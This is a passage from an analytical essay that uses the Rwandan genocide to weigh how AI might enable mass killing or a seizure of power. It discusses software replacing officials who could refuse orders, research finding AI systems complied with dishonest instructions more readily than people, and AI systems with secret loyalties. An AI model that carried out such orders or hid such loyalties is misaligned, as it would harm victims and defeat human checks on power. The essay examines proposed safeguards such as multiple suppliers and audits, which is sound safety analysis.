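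In Rwanda, local officials' ability to refuse orders was a real but weak check on the government. Prefect Habyalimana's refusal helped delay large-scale killing in most of Butare until the government replaced him and sent in armed men. If software had kept the population registers, issued the travel permits and drawn up the patrol rosters, the government could have bypassed him by changing the software's instructions.

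Whether the software would comply is a separate question. Research in *Nature* found that AI systems were often more willing than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. That research concerned cheating, and a system that helps someone cheat may still refuse to help with a massacre. AI developers train their models to refuse requests connected with violence, but whoever controls a model's training can also change what it refuses, an option the interim government did not have with Habyalimana.

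Where human officials remain, they can refuse an AI's orders, so it would have to give them some reason to obey. Luna's employees follow instructions because Andon Labs pays them. A bourgmestre who received orders from an AI would likewise want to know whether the president backed them. If the president did, the AI would be working for him. Otherwise, an official who checked would have grounds to ignore the orders, though he might not check if they seemed routine and came through the usual channels.

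Rival authorities make it easier to refuse orders, as the MDR's early opposition to the killing did for officials in Gitarama. Davidson and colleagues propose a comparable protection for AI, in which governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers so that nobody who controls one supplier controls everything. They also want auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties. Such protection can fail, as it did in Rwanda when many officials from rival parties eventually joined the killing. Having several suppliers would help little if the same government could give orders to all of them.

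The first premise would hold for an AI that worked through a state's officials, because the AI would still depend on local authorities. The lesson from Rwanda would then be mainly about who controls those authorities and whether they can refuse, and only secondarily about how persuasive the AI is.

### Needing few human helpers

An AI might also cause mass death without mass participation. Even in Rwanda, armed groups probably did most of the killing, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how many were needed. A much larger number of civilians helped search for victims, guard roadblocks and cut off escape routes, and their participation made it harder for anyone to hide or object.

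Machines could take over some of this work. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with future systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, military planning and cyber offense. A group with exclusive access to such systems might need far fewer people than the organizers of the Rwandan genocide did. If so, the argument from Rwanda that an AI could not mobilize half a million civilians would be correct but irrelevant, because the AI would not need them.

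This is a forecast, and the experiments on persuasion, obedience and hiring do not test it. One reply is that people still have to build, power and repair the weapons, and much of this work takes place in companies and armies whose members can refuse or report what they see. Each participant also has more power to stop a plan when fewer people are involved.

On the other hand, the organizers of such a plan could choose their helpers, whereas Rwandan recruiters who went from house to house had to take the men they found. Organizers who needed only a few dozen people could rely on existing supporters, and AI has so far proved most effective at getting such people to act.
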